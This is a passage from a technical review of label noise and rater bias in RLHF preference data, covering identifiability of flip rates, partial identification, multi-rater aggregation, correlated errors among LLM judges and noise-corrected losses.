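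More labels on this pair would only measure the 65% more precisely. Labels on other pairs would show how steeply choices rise with length, but if an extra hundred words is really worth c, that slope gives only the sum of c and the bonus k. Pairs of equal length don't help, because both cancel out. Separating them would take some other kind of information, which preference datasets seldom contain. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that these datasets typically record the prompt, the answers and the label, and can't be counted on to include rater IDs.

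Bias towards a position on the screen is much easier to detect, because the same answer can appear on either side. Suppose answer *a* beats answer *b* 70% of the time when it is on the left and 55% of the time when it is on the right. The log-odds are 0.85 and 0.20. Their average, 0.52, measures how much raters prefer *a*, and half their difference, 0.32, measures the bonus for being on the left. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, divide the features of paired comparisons in general into those that vary from one comparison to the next, such as home advantage in sport or position in a list of search results, and those that are fixed for each item. Varying features help to separate an item's merit from other influences, but a fixed feature, such as an answer's length, becomes part of the item's score.

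*Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for the effects to be identifiable. The condition is that the matrix recording which items were compared and the matrix recording the features together have no redundant columns. A column of length differences is redundant because knowing which two answers were compared is enough to calculate each difference.

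Adding a rule can always force a unique solution. Fan, Hou and Yu (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates*, write an item's score as an intrinsic part plus the effect of its features. They note that this gives the model too many parameters, so they require the intrinsic part to be uncorrelated with the features. If length is one of the features, everything it can predict then counts as an effect of length. Suppose three answers of 100, 200 and 300 words have total scores of 0, 1 and 2. The rule attributes the whole difference to length and gives all three the same intrinsic score, even if each longer answer won because it contained another correct fact. This does no harm when the aim is to rank items by total score, but a developer who subtracted the length effect as "bias" would remove real quality.

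The same difficulty arises when people learn from experience. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, analyse a user who repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a fixed chance of success, and learns from the results. A biased user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability

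uμ + v(1 − μ)

This is the identity for noisy labels with different letters. With u = 0.9 and v = 0.2, a biased user sees options that succeed 50% and 80% of the time as succeeding 55% and 76% of the time. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs would make the same choices with the same probabilities if the real rates were 55% and 76%. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore only guess whether the user is biased, however long they watch.

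The proof covers a bias that stays constant. Confirmation bias instead depends on what the user already believes. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect it by interfering with the results, but they leave open whether observation alone is enough.

### Anchor points and irreducibility

Class-conditional noise is easier to handle because every item has the same two flip rates, so one can estimate them from clear cases and apply them to doubtful ones. These clear cases, whose true labels are certain, are called anchor points. Suppose people label an unmistakable photograph of a dog "dog" 90% of the time, and an unmistakable photograph of a cat "dog" 20% of the time. With "dog" as label 1, ρ₁ is 0.1 and ρ₀ is 0.2. If 70% of people label a blurred photograph "dog", the probability that its true label is "dog" is (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.71.

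Without anchor points, even constant flip rates can be impossible to recover. For example, if the observed probabilities for a set of blurred photographs run from 0.1 to 0.9, the labels may be perfect and none of the photographs entirely clear. But the data would be the same if some photographs were perfectly clear, with true probabilities of 0 and 1, and people flipped 10% of all labels.

A weaker condition called irreducibility is also sufficient. The photographs recorded as dogs are a mixture of real dogs and mislabelled cats, and finding the flip rates means finding the proportions of such mixtures. The proportions are ambiguous if the whole population of dog photographs looks like a blend of the cat population and something else, because some apparently mislabelled cats could then be real dogs. Irreducibility means that no blend containing a share of the cat population above zero matches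 the dog population, and vice versa. Anchor points guarantee irreducibility, because if some kind of photograph is common among cats and never occurs among dogs, the dog population cannot contain a hidden share of the cat population. Liu and colleagues show that these conditions, which come from earlier work on mixtures, identify the flip rates for two classes. They also stress that the transition matrix must stay the same across items for the result to hold.

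For preference pairs in random order, class-conditional noise has only one flip rate, so a single anchor would be enough to estimate it. But different anchors give different estimates. Raters get the request to reschedule something for 10 a.m. wrong 2% of the time, which would imply a 2% error rate for the closely matched summaries too, but the real rate in that example was 35%. The Great Wall pair has an error rate of 60%. If that rate applied to every pair, every observed probability would lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a single pair at 0.7 would disprove the assumption.

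If the longer answer is listed first in every pair, constant flip rates such as ρ₁ = 0.02 (when the longer answer is better) and ρ₀ = 0.60 (when the shorter answer is better) describe a constant bias towards length. Raters' choices on a pair whose shorter answer is certainly better give ρ₀, and their choices on a pair whose longer answer is certainly better give ρ₁. Where raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time, the true probability that it is better would be (0.70 − 0.60) / 0.38 = 0.26, so the shorter answer is probably better. This holds only if length sways raters equally whether they are comparing reports of a council meeting or claims about the Moon.

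Once flip rates can vary freely, an anchor reveals only one of the two rates at its own pair. The Great Wall pair shows how often raters wrongly choose the long answer there. It can't show how often they would have missed a better long answer, because the long answer in that pair is the worse one. It also doesn't limit the error rates at other pairs. Anchors are also an unusual sample, since pairs with an obvious winner are likely to be easier than average and questions of taste may have no anchors at all.

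### What limits on the error rates reveal

Someone who can't determine the flip rates may still be able to put an upper bound on them. Suppose the observed probability is 0.7 and both flip rates equal f, which is at most 0.2. The true probability is then (0.7 − f) / (1 − 2f), which rises from 0.70 when f is 0 to 0.83 when f is 0.2.

If the rates can differ but neither exceeds 0.2, the range is wider. The true probability is lowest when all the errors favour the first answer (ρ₁ = 0, ρ₀ = 0.2), which gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. It is highest when they all favour the second (ρ₁ = 0.2, ρ₀ = 0), which gives 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875. Other limits give these ranges:

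| Highest flip rate allowed | True probability if the rates are equal | True probability if they can differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.625 to 0.875 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.50 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.40 to 1 |

Equal rates below one half never put the winner in doubt. With unequal rates, the winner is uncertain whenever the range includes one half. Writing m₁ and m₀ for the highest allowed values of ρ₁ and ρ₀, this happens when

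(1 − m₁) / 2 ≤ observed probability ≤ (1 + m₀) / 2

Trusting a majority for the first answer therefore requires a limit only on the rate of errors that favour that answer. If ρ₀ is at most 0.2, the first answer needs more than 60% of the labels. The lawyers in the previous section chose the longer document 56% of the time when it was meant to be the worse one. If ρ₀ could be that high, a longer answer would need more than 78% of the labels, and many real majorities are smaller than that. A low average error rate does not provide the limit, because an average of 10% can include pairs on which most raters are wrong.

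Econometricians call this approach partial identification and developed it partly for surveys in which people misreport facts about themselves. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, cite evidence that misreporting of food stamp use ranges from 23% in one American survey to 50% in another. Their formula for error rates below a known limit produces the range given above, 0.625 to 0.875.

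The general method, described by Molinari (2008) in *Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data*, writes the observed distribution as a matrix of error probabilities multiplied by the true distribution. It then finds every true distribution that fits the data with some permitted matrix. A range is sharp if it contains every value that fits and no others. The result depends on which matrices one permits. *Skip sequencing* (2008), on questionnaire design, calls a related model of data errors "a formalism without content" until someone adds an upper limit on the errors.

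Mondal and Wang also derive limits from variation in the data. One method needs a variable that affects the true answer but not the error rates, such as a lottery for places on a training programme when the survey asks who took part. As long as the two error rates sum to no more than one, the observed probability must lie between ρ₀ and 1 − ρ₁. If it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 as the truth varies, neither rate can exceed 0.1, and an observed 0.7 means a true probability between 0.67 and 0.78. Wider variation gives tighter limits, and if the observed probability reaches both 0 and 1, there are no errors. This works like having approximate anchor points. For preference data, one would need groups of pairs that raters misjudge at the same rates but that differ in which answer is better.

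Their other method uses something that changes the error rates but not the truth. Their example is the interview format, since people are more likely to be honest in person than by email. For raters, it might be the time allowed. Suppose hurried raters choose the long answer 70% of the time, unhurried ones choose it 55% of the time, and extra time never makes either kind of error more common. The formula then puts the true probability that the long answer is better anywhere from 0 to 0.79, so the drop from 70% to 55% doesn't establish that the short answer is better or that still more time would show it to be. The hurried raters may have been right to favour the long answer, and more time may mostly have removed mistakes that also favoured it.

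A developer who is sure of the direction of a bias, but not its size, can trust the majorities that go against it. Suppose raters make more errors in favour of long answers than against them, and the two error rates sum to less than one. If the short answer gets 70% of the labels, its true probability must be at least 0.7, because the bias worked against it. If the long answer gets 70%, its true probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

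When error rates vary, assuming they are constant can give worse results than estimating a range. Mondal and Wang simulated survey data in which one error rate varied between 0 and 0.2 and the other between 0.2 and 0.4. They compared their ranges with an older method that assumes constant rates and gives a single estimate. For one effect, whose true size was −1.5, the older method's typical error stayed near 0.6 as the sample grew from 500 to 2,000, even though the method used the right distribution for the other random influences. The error in the ends of the range fell from about 0.52 to 0.38. For another effect, the older method was more accurate at 2,000 observations, so a wrong assumption about error rates doesn't make every estimate inaccurate, but researchers couldn't tell from the labels which estimates were affected.

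### Preferences and irrational behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether one can infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents the person's preferences, and a planner p, which turns those preferences into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function fits that behaviour when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't solve the problem.

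Their poker example shows that exactly opposite preferences can explain the same action. Alice has a very strong hand that can lose only if Bob holds two particular cards, and she calls instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have those cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he does have them.

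When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and argue that this favors absurd explanations. One is that a person wants nothing and acts by fixed rules. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives an explanation in which people want the opposite of what they really want and always act against those wants, and this is about as simple as the true explanation.

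For the Great Wall pair, the perfectly rational explanation is that raters want long, confident answers and chose one. A developer who trains on labels without correcting for bias assumes the same. The reversed explanation matches the mirror image in the label-noise example, where raters mostly choose the opposite of what they should.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument against simplicity has a weak step. They conjecture that a reasonable account of human preferences and biases must be complicated, because it has to specify the size of every bias and because people disagree about what is rational. But human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest description of it might turn out to be the reasonable one. The ambiguity between bias and quality does not depend on this conjecture, since both explanations of the 65% preference are simple. If anything, simplicity favours the explanation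 without a bias.

Armstrong and Mindermann still think that a few "normative assumptions" about what counts as a preference or a mistake may be enough to infer the rest. Observation can't supply these assumptions, but *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple one can pick out a complicated set of preferences. The example is a short program that searches an artificial agent's code for a part that assigns values and a part that acts on them. The program could find a reward function far more complicated than itself, though it would find nothing in a human brain.

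The assumptions about people could come from how they already judge each other. *Humans interpreting humans* observes that almost everyone would think a person who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is angry. *Normative assumptions* suggests using regret, since people who think "I shouldn't have done that" are treating their own action as a mistake.

Analyses of preference data already rely partly on similar assumptions. The calculation for screen position measures how much raters favour the left-hand answer, but calling this an error assumes that being on the left doesn't make an answer better, which hardly anyone would dispute. The assumption that length never makes an answer better is just as simple and would make the length bonus measurable, but it is often false.

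*Human irrationality* (2021) finds that treating irrational people as rational can lead to worse conclusions about what they want than ignoring their behaviour, so mistakes in these assumptions matter. But their mistakes provide extra information about their preferences if the model of their irrationality is correct. Whether a rater would regret a label is a more promising guide than a blanket rule about length, because it can differ between pairs. A rater who chose the long answer about the Great Wall and then looked up the facts would probably want to change the label, while one who chose a long answer for its useful detail would not.

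## Does asking several raters solve the problem?

Asking several raters works well against errors they make independently. It does little about errors with a common cause, such as a persuasive wrong answer, because the raters who are fooled outvote those who aren't. Three labels per pair can still provide information that a single label can't.

### Why three labels are enough and two are not

A single label per pair gives one equation for three unknowns: the true probability, ρ₁ and ρ₀. Liu and colleagues prove that three labels are necessary and sufficient to determine the transition matrix T(x), up to swapping the meanings of the two true labels. This result requires the three raters to have the same flip rates and to err independently, given the pair and its true label. Their labels must also be informative, which for two answers means that ρ₁ + ρ₀ ≠ 1.

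Two labels are too few to determine three unknowns; at least three are needed. If the raters are interchangeable, the only information in *n* labels is how many of them favor the first answer, from 0 to *n*. The frequencies of these *n* + 1 outcomes add up to one, so they give only *n* independent equations.

Having enough equations does not guarantee a single solution. For that, Liu and colleagues rely on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest number *r* such that every set of *r* rows is linearly independent. With K possible true labels and *p* recorded ones, the solution is unique up to swapping if

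sum of the *p* Kruskal ranks ≥ 2K + p − 1

An informative T(x) for two answers has a Kruskal rank of 2. Three labels just meet the condition, with 6 on each side. Two labels don't meet it, because the left side is 4 and the right side is 5.

Liu and colleagues also construct two cases that two labels cannot tell apart. The last column shows what a third label adds:

| True probability | ρ₁ | ρ₀ | One rater chooses the first answer | Two raters both choose it | Three raters all choose it |
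|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 62% | 46% | 36.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.242 | 0.07 | 62% | 46% | 34.8% |

The difference in the last column is small, and it would take thousands of sets of three labels to detect it reliably.

If raters can also record a tie, which adds a third class, three labels per item may no longer be enough. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, put the requirement at 2C − 1 labels per item, where C is the number of classes, so three labels for two classes and five for three classes. Liu and colleagues require only three labels in either case, but they assume the rows of T(x) are linearly independent, which is harder to guarantee with more classes.

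### Do preference pairs meet the conditions?

Kruskal's theorem requires each true label to have a positive probability. Applying it to a single pair would require many sets of three labels, with the true label favouring the first answer in some sets and the second in others. This is impossible if the pair has one fixed right answer. In the Great Wall example, the short answer is always better, and each rater independently has the same 60% chance of choosing the long one. Asking a thousand raters would give an accurate estimate of that 60%, but it wouldn't show which answer is better.

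On matters of taste, three users may want different things, so their labels may not share a true label. One could instead ask each of many users about the same pair three times and treat each user's own preference as the true label. The theorem would then give the rate of careless slips, as long as users did not remember their earlier choices. But a user who fell for the same confident falsehood all three times would appear to have made no error.

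Raters may well err independently on a single pair, but its true label is fixed, so the usual solution is to pool pairs with different true labels. This requires the pooled pairs to have the same flip rates. Methods that borrow labels from similar items make the same assumption, but flip rates also vary from pair to pair.

Pooling can correct a wrong majority. Suppose a developer lists the longer answer first and collects pairs in which the longer answer is better half the time. Raters choose the longer answer 98% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. With three or more labels per pair, the developer could recover both rates. With many labels per pair, the developer could conclude that the shorter answer is better when 60% of the labels favor the longer one.

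However, the votes would look the same if the longer answer were better in every pair, with half the comparisons easy (98% correct) and half difficult (60% correct). An analyst can use the theorem to divide the pairs into two hidden groups, but must still assume that the division is between right and wrong rather than between easy and difficult.

Even if the division follows the truth, the two true labels can still be swapped without changing the votes. Choosing between the two solutions requires assuming that raters do better than chance on these pairs. On pairs where a persuasive answer fools 80% of raters whichever answer is better, this assumption leads to the wrong solution.

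### Estimating each rater's reliability

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model for combining several people's labels in 1979. Each item has one hidden true label, and each rater has a personal transition matrix that applies to every item. The method for fitting the model, expectation–maximisation, alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the matrices:

1. Start with the majority vote on each pair as a provisional true label.
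2. Estimate each rater's flip rates from how often that rater departs from the provisional labels.
3. Recalculate the probability that each answer is better, giving more weight to the raters who now look more reliable.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

If errors are symmetrical, each rater's vote is weighted by the log-odds of that rater being right. The weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one who is right 60% of the time, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) cites a proof that this kind of weighted majority is the best possible rule if the weights are accurate enough and raters err independently given the true label. Yu, Ding and Bach (2022), in *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers*, also assume this independence in a more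 general model, which they prove is identifiable up to label swapping under mild conditions.

The original model ignores the item, so it treats a scheduling request and a pair of closely matched summaries as equally hard. GLAD, an extension from 2009, gives each rater *i* an ability αᵢ and each item *j* an ease βⱼ, which is always positive:

P(rater *i* is right about item *j*) = σ(αᵢ × βⱼ)

In GLAD, a rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when the item's ease is 1, and 55% of the time when it is 0.1. A rater with positive ability is never less than 50% likely to be right, however hard the item. GLAD therefore describes errors caused by difficulty well, but it cannot represent pairs that mislead most competent raters.

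### When raters share a reason for error

Suppose that raters are wrong 30% of the time on every pair and err independently. Alternatively, suppose that one pair in five contains a persuasive wrong answer that fools 80% of raters, who err 17.5% of the time on the rest. The average error rate is 30% in both cases, but extra raters help much less in the second:

| | Same error rate on every pair | A persuasive fifth |
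|---|---|---|
| One rater is wrong | 30% | 30% |
| Two raters agree | 58% | 70.5% |
| A majority of three is wrong | 21.6% | 24.4% |
| A majority of nine is wrong | 9.9% | 20.5% |
| A majority of unlimited raters is wrong | 0% | 20% |

With three raters, the two cases give similar results. With nine, the majority is wrong twice as often in the second case, and adding more raters can reduce that error by only another half a percentage point. The raters also agree more in the second case, so a developer who judged quality by agreement would prefer the worse dataset.

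A model with one flip rate for all pairs would estimate an error rate of about 18% from these votes, instead of the true 30%. On the persuasive pairs, 80% of raters choose the same answer, compared with 82.5% on the others, so the persuasive pairs look like slightly harder ordinary pairs on which the majority is correct. When three raters are unanimous, the model would put the chance of error at about 1%, but 19% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong. GLAD would make much the same mistake, because it also treats 80% agreement as evidence that the majority is right.

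### Do human raters share errors?

There is little direct evidence on how strongly raters' errors correlate in preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that the judgments of raters working under the same conditions may shift in the same direction. Their labels would then provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent labels. The paper presents this as a plausible, testable hypothesis and does not estimate the effect's size.

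The combined judgements of the lawyers who compared legal documents recovered the order of the three quality levels almost perfectly, according to *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), which reviews the experiment. A panel that judged only by length would have recovered the same order, so this result alone does not show that pooling works. When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths, the better document won less than half the time, so pooling enough votes like those would produce a confident ranking in the wrong order.

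The majority verdict also depends on who the raters are. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five people judging whether prompts were harmful. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of the more consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of the less consistent ones reversed it on 11. If rater errors were independent and most people were right about each prompt, the choice of raters would affect how often a panel erred but not which verdict it usually reached. Some of the reversals may come from chance or from real differences in values.

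### AI judges as extra raters

Developers often use language models as additional raters because they are cheap. Liu and colleagues warned that labels added this way would probably depend on each other, since different models are trained in similar ways. Recent measurements confirm this, usually by means of an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between errors)

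This is the number of independent raters whose average error rate would be equally precise. In the persuasive-fifth example, the correlation is 0.30, so no number of raters gives more precision than about 3.4 independent ones.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies on questions such as whether one sentence implies another, and counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected under independence.

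On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, the nine models provided as much information as two independent judges. The models' majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, less often than the best single model (95.5%). The Dawid–Skene method also scored 92.7%, and on one set of sentence questions it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote. Kohli found that choosing one model per company did not help and that asking models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

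Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that weaker models were more independent. On RewardBench, five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but were equivalent to only 1.4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the labels concern safety, majority voting reduced their accuracy from an average of 71% to 68%.

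Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels, because accurate judges will all appear to err wherever the reference is wrong. If three judges erred independently on 5% of pairs and 3% of the reference labels were wrong, the apparent correlation between their errors would be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues showed that flipping up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed the correlation for the small open models, but those models were wrong so often that a few bad references would matter less than for accurate judges.

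*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested language models on 84 cases that a specialised judging model had got wrong with high confidence. The language models repeated the errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. But of the 72 cases with several human ratings, the human raters had been unanimous on only five. Some of the shared errors may therefore be cases where people disagree and the AI judges side with the minority.

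Correlated judges can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but the panel was more accurate than any one of them. Errors were less correlated between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53), so a new family added more than a new prompt did. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of strong and weak models were only weakly correlated (0.07). Combining them raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8, but a majority vote of the three strongest models alone was more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%).

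A panel's votes may not reveal that its judges share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on pairs where judges prone to position bias already backed the rejected answer, which made nearly all the majority votes on those pairs wrong. As the share of reversed pairs rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Judged by votes alone, the panel would have seemed more independent, rising from 3.4 effective judges to 6.0, while its majority became less reliable.

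Newer methods try to model the shared causes directly. *CARE* (2026) includes hidden variables besides quality, such as a liking for length, and proves that leaving them out can bias the combined score. *JABER* (2026) allows for two explanations when judges agree, a correct label or a shared bias, and updates both as new judgements arrive. These models are more realistic than one with a single hidden cause. But if every judge favours long answers and good answers tend to be long, the votes alone cannot show which hidden variable is quality.

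### The "surprisingly popular" answer

A majority can be wrong even when some people know the right answer. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In many crowds, most people say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this often also know that others will get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this knowledge of others' mistakes. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then select the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

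For the Great Wall pair, suppose raters know that people choose the long answer 98% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. They do not know for certain which is the case here, and start out thinking the two equally likely. A rater who finds the long answer convincing takes this as evidence that it is better, and predicts that 84% of raters will choose it. A rater who is not convinced predicts 62%. Since 60% of raters are convinced, the average prediction is 75%. Only 60% actually choose the long answer, so the short answer gets 40% of the vote when raters predicted 25%, and is selected because it is surprisingly popular.

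With two answers, this works because each prediction is a weighted average of 98% and 60%. The actual vote is 60% if the short answer is better, which is below any such average, and 98% if the long one is better, which is above it. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) explains that one has to know how people would have voted if the other answer had been correct. The predictions provide this information, which the votes lack. In terms of label noise, it is the second flip rate, which can't be learned even from an anchor point.

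When used with people, the method produced 21.3% fewer errors than simple majority voting, according to MIT's account of the research, across questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and estimates of art prices. This result may not carry over to AI judges. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which combines the answers of language models, describes the method as theoretically weaker than a majority vote in that setting.

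Allowing ties adds a third possible answer, which can also break the guarantee. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) gives an example in which the most surprisingly popular answer is wrong. In that example, two answers are more popular than predicted, which is possible only when there are at least three answers.

Prelec and colleagues say their principle also applies to judgements of artistic merit, but for preference data it would need a clear reference judgement. If 40% of users want a short answer about necklaces and raters expect only 30% to want it, the short answer is surprisingly popular without being better. Developers would also have to ask raters for their predictions, because a record of each person's choice does not include them.

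The method can correct a well-known misconception, but its most serious limitation is that it may select a wrong answer when raters don't know about the bias behind it. Suppose the long Great Wall answer still fools 60% of raters, but they all believe such an answer would fool only 10%. Those who choose the long answer now predict that 90% will do the same, and those who choose the short one predict that 12% will choose the long one. The average prediction is 59%, just below the actual vote of 60%, so the method selects the long answer.

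## What do the methods for estimating error rates assume?

A developer who knew both flip rates for every pair could correct for rater error with one extra line of arithmetic in the training loss. But the labels don't determine these rates, so every estimator adds an assumption about the items or the raters. Researchers have devised and tested most of these assumptions on images, and some that are reasonable for images fail for persuasive answers.

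### Correcting the loss when the rates are known

One approach changes the loss. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to turn any loss into one that noisy labels estimate without bias, for two classes with constant flip rates. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this to any number of classes and called it backward correction, because it multiplies the losses by the inverse of T. Let ℓ₁ be the ordinary loss if the label is 1, and ℓ₀ the loss if it is 0. For two labels, the corrected losses are

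loss for a recorded 1 = [(1 − ρ₀)ℓ₁ − ρ₁ℓ₀] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

loss for a recorded 0 = [(1 − ρ₁)ℓ₀ − ρ₀ℓ₁] / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Suppose a reward model scores *a* above *b* by 2, so that ℓ₁ is 0.13 and ℓ₀ is 2.13, and raters flip 30% of labels in both directions. The corrected loss is −1.37 for a vote for *a* and 3.63 for a vote for *b*. If *a* really is better, 70% of votes go to *a* and 30% to *b*, and the average corrected loss is 0.13, the same as the loss with clean labels.

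The negative loss is a weakness because, on a pair recorded as a win for *a*, the model can lower its loss without limit by widening the reward gap. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) leaves backward correction out of its main analysis because of this instability. The instability gets worse as the sum of the two flip rates approaches one, since the formula then divides by a number close to zero. Patrini and colleagues suggest blending T with a noise-free matrix before inverting it.

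Their alternative, forward correction, changes the prediction instead. If p is the model's probability that the first answer is better, σ(r(a) − r(b)) for a reward model, then the probability that a rater records a 1 is

q = (1 − ρ₁)p + ρ₀(1 − p)

The loss is −log q for a recorded 1 and −log(1 − q) for a recorded 0, where q comes from applying the basic identity for noisy labels to the model's own prediction, p. In the same example, p is 0.88 and q is 0.65. A vote for *b* now has a loss of 1.06 and shifts the scores only about a seventh as strongly as in ordinary training, because at these error rates the vote has a 76% chance of being a flip.

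Backward correction preserves every model's average loss. Forward correction guarantees only that the best model for the noisy labels is also the best for clean ones, provided the model is flexible enough and the loss is a standard one such as logistic loss. But forward correction needs no matrix inversion, and it did better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments on images and film reviews.

Both formulas also work with separate rates for each pair. With the Great Wall rates of 0.02 and 0.60, q can only lie between 0.60 and 0.98, so the model can match the observed 60% only by setting p to zero, the correct value. Correcting with the wrong rates can be worse than not correcting at all. If a developer assumed 30% flips in both directions, the model would match the same 60% with p = 0.75, which gives the false answer a reward lead of 1.10. Ordinary training would give it a lead of 0.41.

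### Reading the rates from the clearest cases

To estimate a constant T, Patrini and colleagues first train a classifier on the noisy labels. For each class, they find the item that the classifier assigns to that class with the highest probability and treat it as an anchor point. The predicted label probabilities for that item become one row of T. This works if every class has items whose true label is certain and if the classifier has learned the noisy probabilities accurately. In their own experiments, estimating T was the main obstacle to near-perfect results. *Beyond Images* (2022) points out that such items are hard to find when the data has low-quality features.

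On preference pairs, this procedure would select the pairs on which raters agree most. It would estimate the flip rate on easy pairs, such as scheduling requests, and apply that estimate to hard ones. If the pair with the most agreement contained a falsehood that fools 99% of raters, the procedure would estimate a flip rate of 1%.

De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, address a different weakness, that a whole row of T depends on the prediction for one item. Such predictions can improve very slowly with more data when each item has many features. In the worst case, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the number of labels, d the number of features and α a measure of how smoothly the probabilities vary. With α = 1 and ten features, halving the error takes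 4,096 times as many labels, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

Their method therefore averages over a group of items. For each class, it learns a rule that accepts at least a chosen share of the items while letting in as few labels from other classes as possible. The label frequencies among the accepted items then estimate the flip rates. The error has two parts, one of which shrinks with the square root of the number of accepted items, like the error of an average. The other comes from accepting items that don't belong to the class. With two labels, the bound multiplies the share of these items by 2/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₀). If both flip rates are 35%, each percentage point of wrongly accepted items can add 6.7 points of error.

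In tests on handwritten digits and a dataset of letters, the method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the anchor-point method's error levelled off. But de Juan and colleagues assume that the noise depends only on the true label. With preference pairs, the rule would accept the pairs on which raters disagree least, so more data would give a more precise estimate of the error rate on easy comparisons.

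Anchor points can also help to estimate rates that vary. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, assume that people label an item by looking at its parts, and that each part has its own transition matrix. They train a network on the noisy labels and describe each item as a weighted mixture of *r* parts, with weights h₁(x) to hᵣ(x) that add up to one. The item's matrix is then the same mixture of the part matrices P¹ to Pʳ:

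T(x) ≈ h₁(x)P¹ + … + hᵣ(x)Pʳ

At an anchor point, the observed labels give one row of T(x). With at least *r* anchor points per class, Xia and colleagues can solve for the part matrices and then work out T(x) for every other item. They acknowledge that requiring anchor points and using the same weights for an item and its matrix may both be strong assumptions, and they add an adjustable term to the matrix in case either fails.

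This model can represent directional error. Suppose one part stands for a large difference in length, with a flip rate of 0.02 when the longer answer is better and 0.60 when the shorter one is, and another part stands for a simple instruction, with a flip rate of 0.02 in both directions. A pair that is an equal mixture of the two has a ρ₀ of 0.31. But to learn the 0.60 rate, the method needs anchor points at which the much shorter answer is certainly better. When a dataset has no known anchor points, Xia and colleagues look for them in the noisy labels. Raters mostly vote for the longer answer on these pairs, so a developer would have to supply the anchor points from another source, such as fact-checking.

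Xia and colleagues tested the part-based method on several image datasets and one collection of news texts. They report that it was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes) when half the labels were wrong. The advantage seems to depend on the details of the simulated noise. *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used a modified version of that noise, and the part-based method then led the best earlier method by only 0.6 points.

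### Treating confident predictions as correct

Yang and colleagues' own method replaces the true label with the Bayes-optimal label, which is whichever label is more probable for the item. The Bayes-optimal label is fixed even when the true label can vary for the same item, and one can sometimes infer it from noisy data. If no flip rate exceeds a known limit ρ_max, any label with an observed probability above (1 + ρ_max)/2 must be the Bayes-optimal one. The same threshold applies when deciding whether to trust a majority of raters who may be biased.

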